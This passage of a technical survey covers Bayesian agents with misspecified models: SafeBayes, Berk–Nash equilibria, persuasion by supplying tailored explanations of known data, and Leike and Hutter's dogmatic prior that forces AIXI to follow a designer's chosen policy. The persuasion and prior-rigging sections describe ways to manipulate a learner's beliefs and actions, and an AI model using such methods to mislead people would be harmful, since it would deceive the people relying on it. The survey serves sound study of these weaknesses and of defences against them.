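The mixture's log loss was lower than that of the best single candidate. The formula that connects log loss with squared error applies only to single candidates, and a mixture of candidates is usually not a candidate. The complicated models gave very precise predictions for the observations at zero, which reduced the mixture's log loss by more than bad predictions elsewhere increased it. In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture was so far ahead of the best candidate that the agent's prior gave such a lead a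 probability below exp(−30). Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The agent's regret was negative throughout this period, even though its squared error was three times too large.

### Repair by a smaller learning rate

Their remedy, SafeBayes, applies Hedge to log loss with a learning rate η that can be below the Bayesian value of 1. It chooses η from the data as follows:

1. It takes a grid of learning rates, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment.
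2. For each rate, it goes through the observations in order. Before each one, it computes the weights from the earlier observations.
3. It then records the average of the candidates' log losses on the new observation, weighted by those weights.
4. It picks the rate with the lowest total.

Step 3 takes the weighted average of the candidates' log losses, whereas the usual score is the log loss of the mixture. Suppose two equally weighted candidates assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to an event that then happens. The mixture assigns it 0.5 and loses 0.69 nats, but the candidates' losses average 1.20 nats. SafeBayes therefore penalizes spreading weight over candidates that disagree. A lower learning rate tends to reduce this penalty but slows learning, and the total in step 4 balances the two effects.

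In most runs with wrong models, SafeBayes chose a learning rate η of about 0.4 after 100 observations. It predicted far better than standard Bayes. It needed about twice as much data as in the control experiment, which is reasonable because half of the observations carried almost no information. In the control experiment, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Bayesian methods for choosing η failed because they favoured rates close to 1.

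Grünwald proved earlier that SafeBayes finds the best candidate if the prior puts enough weight near it, the agent averages its posteriors over time, and the probabilities that any two candidates give the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. The regression models violate the last condition, so the evidence for SafeBayes in this case comes only from the simulations.

The agent doesn't need the repair if its goal is to minimize log loss, or if its set contains the truth. Under weak conditions, the agent is also safe with any learning rate below 1 if no mixture of the candidates is closer to the truth than the best single candidate. No mixture is ever closer if the set is convex, meaning that it already contains every mixture of its members. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause trouble, and leave open how often real data do the same.

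### A classifier that never recovers

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that an agent with infinitely many candidates may never recover. Their candidates are classifiers, which assign each input to one of two classes but give no probabilities. To use Bayes' rule, Grünwald and Langford follow the common practice of assuming that each classifier is equally likely to err on every input, which is false in their example.

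Suppose one classifier in the set errs on 20% of examples and all the others, the poor classifiers, err on 35%. The poor classifiers are all right on the 30% of examples that are easy. On the other 70%, each is right or wrong with equal chance, independently of the others. After m examples, a given poor classifier has a perfect record with probability about 2^(−0.7m), so at least one of the first 2^(0.7m) or so poor classifiers has probably made no errors.

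Whether Bayes' rule gives this lucky classifier more weight than the good one depends on the prior. Grünwald and Langford assume that the prior weight of the k-th classifier falls roughly as 1/k, so the lucky one starts about 0.7m bits behind (a bit is 0.69 nats). The good classifier errs on 20% of examples and loses 0.722 bits per example, while the lucky one loses almost nothing, so after m examples the lucky one is ahead by about 0.022m bits. For 1,000 examples this is 22 bits, or odds of about four million to one, if we ignore smaller terms. With more data, this classifier makes mistakes and another lucky one takes its place, but the agent's error rate on new examples stays near 35%.

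In general, if the best classifier has error rate μ, the agent's error rate can stay arbitrarily close to H(μ)/2, where H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). The gap between the two rates peaks at 16 percentage points, when μ = 0.2. The theorem requires a slowly falling prior on the classifiers and a prior on their error rates that rules none out. Grünwald and Langford also show that picking the classifier with the lowest upper bound on its true error rate does find the best one.

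### When the agent's actions shape its data

Berk's theorem assumes that the agent has no effect on what it observes. For agents that act, the economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a combination of behaviour and belief that can sustain itself. A single agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

- Its action is optimal given its belief.
- Its belief gives all the weight to the candidates closest in KL divergence to the true distribution of outcomes under that action.

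The action may be a random mix of several. Esponda and Pouzo also cover games with several players.

One of their examples is a monopolist who has no costs and doesn't know how demand depends on price. She charges a price x, sells y units and believes that y = a − bx plus standard normal noise. Suppose average sales are really 20 − 2x, so the best price is 5 and the average profit is 50. A supplier gives her only candidates with b = 0.5 and lets her learn the intercept a. At price x, the best-fitting intercept satisfies a − 0.5x = 20 − 2x, so a = 20 − 1.5x. Given a, the price she believes is most profitable is a/(2b), which equals a when b = 0.5. Both equations hold at x = a = 8. She then expects to sell 4 units and does sell 4 on average, but her average profit is only 32.

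For any positive slope b, the same steps give an equilibrium price of 20/(b + 2), so the supplier determines the price by choosing the slope.

| Slope supplied | Intercept learned | Price charged | Expected and actual average sales | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 (true) | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 8 | 32 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

In every row, the monopolist's forecast is correct on average at the price she charges. Her errors concern prices she doesn't try, so even a test against her own sales would not reveal them.

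Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They assume that the agent believes its environment is stable, that the set of parameters is closed and bounded, and that predictions change continuously with the parameters. They also assume that any candidate that rules out a possible outcome has other candidates arbitrarily close to it that rule out none. The converse result is weaker, because there may be equilibria that an agent that always optimizes exactly cannot reach, whatever reasonable prior it starts with.

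Behaviour need not converge. Suppose the monopolist can charge only 4 or 8 and has two candidates for average sales at price x, 15 − 0.75x and 14 − 1.25x. At a price of 4 she sells 12 units on average, as the first candidate predicts. But that candidate also predicts sales of 9 at a price of 8, for a profit of 72 instead of 48, so she raises the price. She then sells 4 units on average, as the second candidate predicts. The second candidate also predicts a profit of 36 at a price of 4, compared with 32 at a price of 8, so she goes back to 4.

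On average, each period at the lower price shifts the evidence 4.5 nats toward the first candidate, and each period at the higher price shifts it 12.5 nats toward the second. If she always picks the price that looks best for the coming period, these shifts cancel when she charges the lower price, 4, about 74% of the time. That mix of prices is a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which she gives the first candidate a probability of 1/7. Esponda and Pouzo note that Nyarko (1991) found a case with no steady price.

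### Offering a better rival

An outsider who sees the monopolist's mistake could offer her a better model. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies when such an offer succeeds. The agent in the paper acts on one model at a time and compares it with a rival by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the rival divided by their probability under the current model. The agent switches if the factor exceeds a threshold above 1. A model persists against a rival if an agent that starts with the model has a positive probability of eventually settling on it permanently.

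Ba's first theorem is that a model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only this model has a positive probability of settling on. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's predictions about the outcomes of its own actions are exactly right. Ba assumes that the agent has finitely many actions, that each model has finitely many parameter values, and that no model rules out an outcome that can occur.

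The monopolist who charges 8 is in such an equilibrium if we allow only whole-number prices and intercepts within some range. Suppose someone offers her the true demand curve, 20 − 2x. At a price of 8, both models predict average sales of 4, so her data give her no reason to switch. One period at a price of 4 would favour the true curve by about 18 nats on average, or odds of more than 60 million to one, but she has no reason to try that price under her own model.

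The protection depends on how sure the agent is at the start. Ba shows that when her prior is more spread out, someone can construct a rival model that is certain to displace a wrong one. A supplier who wants a wrong model to last must therefore also choose the prior weights on the model's parameter values.

If a model fails to persist against some rival, it also fails against some rival close to it, because a blend of the model with a little of the truth fits better. Wrong models persist more easily if rivals must belong to the same family, such as straight demand lines with slightly different slopes. It is then enough that the agent can settle on a single action in a Berk–Nash equilibrium where no nearby member of the family fits strictly better.

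In one of Ba's applications, very pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market, so they never see the returns that would correct their beliefs. Very optimistic investors trade and gradually learn the truth.

Ba finds that if an agent can consider unlimited rivals to its current model, even the true model may fail to persist, because some rival will fit the noise in the data. Her results still hold if the agent considers at most a fixed number of rivals and sets a high enough threshold for switching. An agent without these limits is especially vulnerable to rivals tailored to data it has already seen.

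A single false rival can also permanently displace the true model. Ko's *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) applies Ba's switching rule to a seller who announces a test of product quality. The buyers compare his true description of the test with a rival model in which the test is worthless but products pass equally often. Suppose 30% of products are good, and all the good ones and three in seven of the bad ones pass. Half of the products that pass are then good, and we suppose this is just enough to make buyers willing to buy. Each bad product that passed the test multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of the rival by 0.6/(3/7) = 1.4. If the first three purchases are all bad, which happens one time in eight, the factor reaches 2.7, and buyers with a switching threshold of 2.5 abandon the true model.

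The buyers then put the chance of a good product at 30% whatever the test result, so they stop buying and no longer learn which products are good. Both models give the same overall pass rate, so the Bayes factor between them never changes again. In Ko's model, the seller can prevent this by using a test that fully reveals quality.

### Choosing the most confident model

Some agents choose between models based on how confident the people proposing them are. Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2019), in *Competing Models*, study which of several Bayesians is most confident when they all see the same data but use different sets of variables in a linear regression. The most confident person is the one with the lowest expected squared error by their own calculation. They show that this error consists of the estimated noise and the uncertainty about the coefficients, which grows with the number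 of variables.

A regression with p coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ² has an expected squared prediction error of about σ²(1 + p/n). Suppose a small model uses one variable and treats everything else as noise, with σ² = 1.2, while a larger model uses ten variables and has σ² = 1. With 20 observations, the expected error is 1.26 for the small model and 1.5 for the larger one. With 200 observations, it is 1.21 for the small model and 1.05 for the larger one. The larger model has the lower expected error once there are more than about 44 observations.

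Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with enough data, a model that omits a relevant variable never wins, although one with superfluous variables still can. With little data, the winner tends to have fewer variables than the true process. The small-sample result assumes normal and inverse gamma priors and, except in the case of a single observation, they derive it by letting the priors become more dogmatic as the data grow. A supplier whose simple model is wrong therefore does best if the agent chooses early.

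### Rivals that fit equally well

Berk's theorem doesn't say which candidate wins when several are equally close to the truth. Jin answers this for models whose parameters vary continuously. In his example, a worker tries to explain a poor career by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of each explanation is

½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²],

where d is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It is zero if q = 0, whatever her circumstances, and also if q = c = d, where bad circumstances exactly cancel out real ability. Both explanations fit perfectly, but Jin proves that she ends up blaming her ability alone.

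This happens because more of the parameter values near that explanation fit almost as well. After n observations, she can hardly distinguish a divergence below about 1/n from zero. Near q = 0, this leaves a strip of values with a width of order 1/√n. Near q = c = d, q and c must both be within about 1/√n of d, so the area is of order 1/n. The odds in favour of self-blame therefore grow roughly as √n, so going from 100 to 10,000 observations multiplies them by about ten.

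Under Jin's general theorem, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest local learning coefficient, which is low when an explanation needs few exact coincidences. The theorem holds for any smooth prior that is positive everywhere on a closed, bounded and convex set of parameters. Predictions must depend on the parameters in a sufficiently regular way, and all best-fitting parameters must make the same predictions. Jin also shows that an agent switching between models by Ba's rule settles on the one with the smaller coefficient.

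The result depends on the worker having a continuous range of parameters. If a supplier gave her only two candidates, one with no ability and one with q = c = d, the two would make identical predictions, so their weights would never change from the prior.

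## Persuasion by offering explanations of known data

A persuader can change an agent's beliefs without providing new data, by offering a new explanation of data the agent already has. For example, estate agents tell buyers that houses in an area are expensive because of its schools. The persuader sees the data before choosing the explanation, so even a false explanation can fit the data closely.

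Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse this kind of influence. A persuader and a receiver start with the same beliefs about some state of the world, such as whether a fund is good, and both see the same record of past outcomes. Persuasion then takes four steps:

1. The persuader proposes a model, which gives the probability of the record in each possible state.
2. The receiver works out the model's fit, which is the probability it gives to the record, averaged over her prior beliefs about the state.
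3. She adopts the model if it fits at least as well as the one she already has.
4. She applies Bayes' rule with the adopted model alone and acts on the result.

The receiver cannot think of models herself, and she ignores the persuader's motives and the fact that he wrote his model after seeing the record. But he cannot change her prior beliefs by assertion alone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that without this restriction he could make her believe anything, by telling her that her prior was wrong and that the recorded events were bound to happen.

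### The trade-off between fit and movement

For any one state, let p be its prior probability, q the probability the persuader wants the receiver to give it, and ℓ the probability of the record in that state according to his model. Bayes' rule says that q = pℓ/fit, so fit = pℓ/q. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1,

fit ≤ p/q for every state.

The state whose probability rises by the largest factor sets the tightest limit. The persuader can reach this limit with a model in which that state always produces the record.

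Suppose 20% of funds are good, and a broker wants an investor to believe that a particular fund is good with probability 0.8. His model can have a fit of at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. He reaches that limit by claiming that every good fund and one in sixteen bad funds produce a record like this fund's. If the investor already holds the true model and its fit is 0.4, she rejects his model because it fits less well. The highest probability he can then persuade her to accept is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

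If a model fits the known data well, the data are unsurprising under that model and give the receiver little reason to change her beliefs. The better her current model fits, the closer the persuader has to keep her to her prior beliefs.

### Noisy data

Now suppose the record consists of ten yearly results, each above or below the market, and that each result is really a coin toss, whether the fund is good or bad. The true model gives any particular sequence a probability of 1/1,024. The broker's model still has a fit of 0.25, which is 256 times as high, so the investor adopts it. The broker could even convince her that the fund is certainly good, since a model that implies this can have a fit of 0.2. Three results would be enough for that, because the true model's fit would be 1/8. Twenty would be enough to convince her of a state with a prior probability of one in a million.

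The true model fits badly partly because it is judged on the exact order of the results. If five of the ten results were above the market and the investor judges each model only on that count, the true model's fit rises to 252/1,024, or 0.246, and the broker cannot raise her belief above 0.81. Using the count limits the broker only when that count is fairly likely under the true model. If three results were above the market, the true model's fit is 0.117, and the broker can again claim certainty.

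These figures assume that the receiver will consider any model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also give an example with a narrower choice of models. An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who initially considers every success rate equally likely, and correctly assumes that the rate never changed, gives the next company a 57% chance. A persuader tells her that the rate changed after the second company, so only the last three count, which raises her estimate to 80%. She believes him because his model fits the five results better, with a fit of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 compared with 1/60 for the true model.

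If an investor were open to any model, a persuader could raise her estimate of an entrepreneur's chance of success to 99%. He would claim that entrepreneurs in the top sixtieth of success rates always produce a record like this one, and that no others do. He can mislead her much less if she considers only models in which the success rate changes at some date.

More data can make the receiver easier to mislead if she is willing to reinterpret them, because the true model's fit falls as the record grows. If she accepts only the true interpretation of some data, enough of those data will lead her to the truth. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's simulations of coin tosses, the persuader could choose only how many of the latest tosses counted as relevant. His average influence on the receiver's estimate still grew with the length of the record, even though she always compared his model with the true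 one.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the theory to *Good to Great*, Jim Collins's 2001 management book. Collins selected 11 companies that each had 15 years of exceptional stock returns and looked for what they had in common, such as humble managers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare two models of the companies' returns over 30 years. In one, the average return changed at the start of the 15 exceptional years, and in the other it stayed the same throughout. The record was eight times as likely under the model with a change as under the model without one. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and when those years were included, the model with a change was 25% less likely than the other. They note that the book was still a bestseller in 2016–2017.

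### Competing persuaders

A second persuader does not necessarily bring the receiver closer to the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if the investor is open to any model, and one persuader wants her estimate to be as high as possible while another wants it as low as possible, the only stable outcome is her prior belief. Any other belief requires a model with a fit below 1, so the persuader who dislikes that belief can win with a better-fitting model that keeps her closer to her prior. She ends up with a model in which the record was inevitable whatever the state, so she learns nothing from it. In the entrepreneur example, she goes back to 50%, although the record justifies 57%. Opposing lawyers in a trial can likewise cancel out all the evidence that is open to interpretation.

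An honest adviser does better by overstating how well the true model explains the past. Bayes' rule gives the same beliefs if every probability a model assigns to the record is multiplied by the same number. The adviser can therefore multiply the true model's probabilities by about 29, so that an entrepreneur with a 60% success rate would be certain to produce the record. The investor still reaches the correct estimate of 57%, but the model's fit rises from 1/60 to 0.48. A persuader who wants her to be optimistic can then raise her estimate to at most 76%, compared with 99% if the adviser offers the true model unaltered. This protection requires the adviser to misrepresent how random the record was.

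### Public and private messages

A persuader with several receivers may need to send each a different model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider two investors, Pat and Oscar, who have both seen a fund earn high returns and will buy it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. Pat has a prior of 20% and a current model with a fit of 0.35, while Oscar has a prior of 40% and a current model with a fit of 0.64. A broker who talks to each privately can raise Pat's belief to 0.2/0.35 = 57% and Oscar's to 0.4/0.64 = 62.5%.

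The broker can't persuade both Oscar and Pat with the same message. To offer Oscar a model that fits the data as well as his current one, the broker must say that at least 40% of bad funds also earn high returns. Pat will buy only if he believes that share is at most 25%. He finds the model meant for Oscar more convincing than his own, but it leaves his belief that the fund is good at 38%, which is too low for him to buy.

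A public message can even lose the broker a sale. If Pat's prior were 25%, he would buy the fund under his own model, but the model that persuades Oscar would lower Pat's belief to 45%, and he would not buy. A single message is enough when the receivers share the same prior or current model.

### Averaging the models

A Bayesian that used a mixture would keep some weight on its old model instead of discarding it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam examine this case too, giving the two models equal prior weights. When there are two states, the persuader's best choice is a model that implies certainty in the state he favours. That model has a fit of p, so the receiver's belief can rise to

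p(1 + ℓ)/(p + F),

where F is the fit of her present model and ℓ is the probability that it gives to the record in the favoured state. The table applies this to an investor with a prior of 0.2 whose present model treats the record as uninformative, so that ℓ = F.

| Fit of the present model | Highest belief if she picks the best-fitting model | Highest belief if she averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
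| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1/1,024 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

Averaging makes her easier to persuade when her own model fits very well, because she also gives some weight to a model that fits worse. When the data are noisy, averaging barely protects her. If the broker offers the model that moves her belief to 0.8, that model fits the data 256 times as well as the true one, so it receives 256/257 of the weight, or 99.6%.

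### Charging a model for the menu it came from

Equal prior weights don't account for the broker having chosen his model after seeing the results. He could have written a similar model for any of the 1,024 possible sequences. Under each model, good funds would always produce one particular sequence, while bad funds would produce that sequence one time in sixteen and otherwise produce one of the other 1,023 at random. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Schwartzstein and Sunderam.

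Suppose the investor gives half of her prior weight to the truth and divides the other half equally among these 1,024 models. The offered model starts with 1/1,024 of the truth's weight but fits the data 256 times as well, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the truth. If she averages only these two, her belief that the fund is good rises from 0.2 to 0.32.

She can remove the remaining error by including the 1,023 models that the broker didn't mention. These all rule out a good fund, because under each one a good fund would have produced a different sequence. The true model ends up with 1/2 of the weight, the broker's model with 1/8 and the unmentioned models with 3/8. Her belief is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2, the same as her original belief.

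The penalty also delays acceptance of honest explanations, because it lowers their prior weight. A correct model that gains 0.1 nats per observation on its rival needs about 69 more observations to make up for it. The investor must also know how large the menu was, and a persuader has an incentive to say that he considered only one model. For *Good to Great*, the advantage was a factor of eight, so a reader who applied the penalty would have rejected the story if more than eight similar ones had been equally available.

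Schwartzstein and Sunderam let the receiver put prior weights on models after hearing them, which could penalize complicated ones. They also study a sceptical receiver who multiplies the fit of any self-serving model by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1/1,024, the broker in the example with ten results could not persuade the investor at all. But such a receiver also rejects accurate models that suit the person proposing them.

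New data can also test the persuader's model, as they did for Collins's companies, as long as he cannot revise it afterwards. Holding him to his earlier statements is not enough. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that he can say the data so far were inevitable and nothing can be learned from them, then offer his preferred model just before the receiver decides.

### How people choose between explanations

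Experiments on human receivers suggest that many people pick a single model. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) review this work in *Causal Persuasion* and report that supplied causal narratives changed people's beliefs in experiments by Barron and Fries and by Kendall and Charles. In *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, Jain (2023) cites Barron and Fries as evidence that people prefer models that fit the data better.

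According to Burkovskaya and Starkov, Aina and Schneider found that people do not weight models by fit as Bayes' rule requires, and that many rely only on the model that fits best. Ambuehl and Thysen found that when people could not identify the correct model, some chose by fit and others reasoned from the worst case. Their participants were good at rejecting models that the data contradicted, but this would not protect them from a false model that fits the data. Kendall and Oprea found that people struggle to form their own models. That finding supports the assumption that receivers depend on someone else to supply models, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule for choosing between models describes only some receivers.

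### Explanations offered before the data

A persuader can also supply several models before anyone knows the data, and the outcome then determines which one the receiver adopts. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) gives the example of a politician who wants a voter to regard him as the rightful winner whatever result the authorities announce. Before the election, he tells her both that the system is fair and that it may be rigged.

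Suppose a voter thinks a candidate is 60% likely to be the rightful winner. Under the fair model, the announced result is always right, and under the rigged model, it is always wrong. If the authorities announce that he won, that announcement has probability 0.6 under the fair model and 0.4 under the rigged one, so she adopts the fair model and becomes certain that he is the rightful winner. If they announce that he lost, the probabilities are reversed, so she adopts the rigged model and again becomes certain that he is the rightful winner.

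This strategy has limits because the models compete with each other. With two possible announcements, each model's fits add up to 1, so each model can win on the announcement meant for it only if their fits on those announcements add up to at least 1. Given the limit of p/q on each fit, if the voter's prior is 0.2, the highest belief the politician can guarantee whichever announcement is made is 0.4. If her prior is 0.5, any belief can have a fit of at least 0.5, so he can produce any pair of beliefs. Aina proves that a receiver with a 50–50 prior is fully persuadable in this sense. The persuader has more freedom when there are more possible signals, and less when the receiver already holds a model.

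Averaging the models fully protects a Bayesian voter in the election example. If she gives each model half of her weight before the election, she stays at 60% after either announcement because the two models' conclusions cancel out. When the models and their weights are fixed in advance, her possible later beliefs, weighted by the mixture's probabilities, must average to her prior, so no set of models can raise her belief after every outcome. This does not protect the investor, because the broker adds his model after seeing the results.

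### Designing data for a hostile interpreter

An honest supplier of data can also plan for misinterpretation. In Jain's model, a researcher designs a study to help a voter decide on an immigration policy. A politician who always wants the voter to support the policy sees the result and offers his own interpretation. The voter adopts whichever interpretation fits the result better, favouring the researcher's if there is a tie.

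The voter thinks the policy is good with probability 0.4. She gains 2 from supporting a good policy, 0 from supporting a bad one and 1 from opposing either, so she supports it only if her belief that it is good is at least 0.5. If the study always reveals the truth, it produces evidence against the policy whenever the policy is bad, so the researcher's model has a fit of 0.6 on such evidence. The politician can claim that good policies always produce this evidence and bad ones produce it two-thirds of the time. His model fits the evidence better, at 0.8, and raises her belief to exactly 0.5, so she supports the policy whatever the study finds.

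The researcher's best response is a less informative study. It still produces opposing evidence whenever the policy is bad, but now also produces it half the time when the policy is good. The fit of the researcher's model to this evidence rises to 0.8, and the politician has no model that both fits better and wins the voter's support.

| Study | Politician interprets the result | Voter's expected gain |
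|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | No | 1.4 |
| Partly informative | Yes | 1.2 |
| None | No | 1.0 |
| Fully informative | Yes | 0.8 |

Even with the best study, the politician's presence leaves the voter 0.2 worse off, but the fully informative study would leave her worse off than no data. Jain proves that the best study never does worse than no data if the receiver trusts both sides equally. If she trusts the researcher less, every informative study may harm her. When the politician's interests are exactly opposed to the voter's, it is best to provide no information.

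If the voter averaged over models, the fully informative study would be safe here. By Schwartzstein and Sunderam's formula, opposing evidence could then leave her with a belief of at most 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, which is too low for her to support the policy. The researcher's model fits well enough to keep most of the weight when averaged with a model that implies certainty, but the true model of ten random results does not.

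### Choosing which variables to reveal

Burkovskaya and Starkov study a persuader who controls which variables the receiver knows about. The receiver sees the full joint distribution of those variables, as if she had unlimited data, so the persuader cannot exploit sampling noise. He also proposes a causal diagram, which must imply exactly the statistical dependences and independences that she sees. A naive receiver accepts any such diagram, while a sophisticated one accepts a causal claim only if all such diagrams of the revealed variables agree on it.

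In the main example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. Suppose half of all people are able, and 80% of able people take an MBA, compared with 20% of the others. Half of people also have long job experience, regardless of ability, and anyone who is able or has long experience earns a lot. The degree has no effect on pay, but 90% of people with an MBA earn a lot, compared with 60% of those without one.

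The school reveals degrees, earnings and experience but not ability. MBAs are equally common among people with short and long experience, but among high earners, 80% of those with short experience have one, compared with 50% of those with long experience. Only one causal diagram of these three variables matches this pattern, and in it both the MBA and experience raise earnings. If high earnings instead led people to take MBAs, experience and MBAs would be correlated in the whole population. Even a sophisticated employee therefore accepts the school's false claim that the MBA raises earnings. More data would not help her, because her candidate diagrams leave out hidden common causes.

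To correct someone's belief that a degree directly raises earnings, an employer has to reveal ability, which affects both. Once that person compares people of equal ability, the degree no longer predicts earnings. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's version, social skills also affect both education and pay, and revealing only one of the two common causes does not change the belief. A persuader may have to reveal every common cause to show that there is no direct link, while one or two suitable variables can be enough to establish a causal claim.

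The school cannot convince a sophisticated receiver that a causal relation runs opposite to its true direction, whichever variables it chooses, but it could convince a naive receiver who starts without a model.

The order in which persuaders speak also matters. Suppose the employer first reveals a scholarship lottery that affects who takes an MBA but has no effect on earnings. The data then appear to show that high earnings lead people to take MBAs, which is also false. If the school then reveals experience, no diagram of the four variables is consistent with the data, so the school has no model to propose. Burkovskaya and Starkov contrast this advantage for the first speaker with Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule, under which a later persuader can win with a better-fitting model. A regulator could rule out both false stories by revealing ability and social skills first, but this takes one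 more variable than either false story needs.

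## A prior that makes the agent AIXI follow a chosen policy

In many of the cases so far, the supplier misled an agent by keeping the truth off its list. AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, instead has a list of all the environments that a computer program could simulate. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It picks the action with the highest expected future reward according to its mixture, giving later rewards less weight. No real computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what an agent could achieve with unlimited computing power.

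AIXI needs a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some positive weight. In the standard version, an environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of 2^(−K), so a 10-bit environment starts with about a thousandth and a 100-bit one with about 10^(−30). These lengths depend on the programming language, which is set by the choice of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. A designer can't leave any environment out, and can change the weights only by choosing a different machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice is enough to make AIXI follow almost any policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible history.

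### The dogmatic prior

Their construction starts from any universal prior, with mixture ξ, and any computable policy π that the designer wants AIXI to follow. It has five steps:

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. From the agent's first deviation onward, ν pays a reward of zero forever.
2. A program can simulate ν, so ν is already in AIXI's set. Give it an extra weight of 1/2 and multiply all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is also universal.
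3. While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
4. Let V be the average future reward that ξ predicts for following π, with later rewards counting for less. Since ν predicts the same, following π is worth at least V. Deviating is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) in total, which is less than ε.
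5. AIXI therefore follows π whenever V is above ε.

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment keeps a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.909, as long as AIXI follows π. Deviating then has a value of at most 0.091, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so.

Suppose AIXI can play one of two slot machines in each round. The left one pays 0.2 on average and the right one 0.9. The chosen policy π is to always play left. AIXI's estimate of π's value settles near 0.2. Unless that estimate first falls to 0.1, AIXI never plays the right-hand machine, and over 10,000 rounds it earns about 7,000 less than it could have. In an example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at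 random.

One deviation followed by a positive reward would prove ν false and reduce its weight to zero. But AIXI assigns a 91% probability to losing all future rewards if it deviates. It deviates only if π yields so little reward that AIXI has almost nothing to lose.

### The same prior in the hands of a predictor

The dogmatic prior does very little harm to an agent that only predicts. The new mixture assigns any record of outcomes at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ assigned it, so the agent's total log loss rises by at most ln(2/ε), however many rounds there are. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 3.0 nats.

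To see the difference, imagine a spectator who has AIXI's dogmatic prior but watches someone else play the slot machines. The first time the player tries the right-hand machine, the spectator is 91% sure that the rewards will stop. If the player wins something, the spectator's excess log loss from this surprise is ln 11, or 2.4 nats. The punishing environment is then gone from the spectator's mixture for good. (The overall limit is 3.0 and not 2.4 because the new prior weights add up to only 0.55.)

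| ε | Weight of the punishing environment while AIXI obeys | Most that deviating can be worth | Most the change can cost a predictor, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 7.6 |

The designer can make AIXI follow ever worse policies by lowering ε, while the harm to a predictor grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The choice of universal machine also matters little for prediction in general. Leike and Hutter note that when a predictor uses the standard prior on a computable sequence of bits, it makes at most a constant multiple of as many errors as the length of the shortest program for that sequence. Changing the machine changes this length by at most a constant, a result known as an invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

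AIXI has only an on-policy guarantee. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever. The monopolist in a Berk–Nash equilibrium was also right about everything she observed, but none of her candidate models was true. AIXI's candidates include the true environment if it is computable, but this doesn't help, because the true environment and the punishing one give the same rewards until AIXI deviates from the chosen policy.

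### How far the designer's control extends

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy π, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost the same reward as π in every environment. Later rewards count for less, so AIXI needs to follow π only for a limited time. If each reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, the first 459 rounds make up 99% of the total value. There are finitely many histories of that length, so the designer can choose an ε smaller than the value ξ gives π after any of them. If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, the same argument also works for uncomputable policies.

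In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) adapts the proof to sets that do not contain their own mixture. Each candidate gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives no reward after a deviation. The designer assigns prior probability 1 − ε to the twins and ε to the originals, so deviating is worth at most ε. A supplier can therefore apply the method to an ordinary Bayesian agent with a modest list of candidates, if the list may include such twins.

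This method fails if no candidate contains a permanent punishment. Leike and Hutter give the example of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state it has left. If all the candidates are of this kind and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as the best possible policy.

### Priors that make every action look the same

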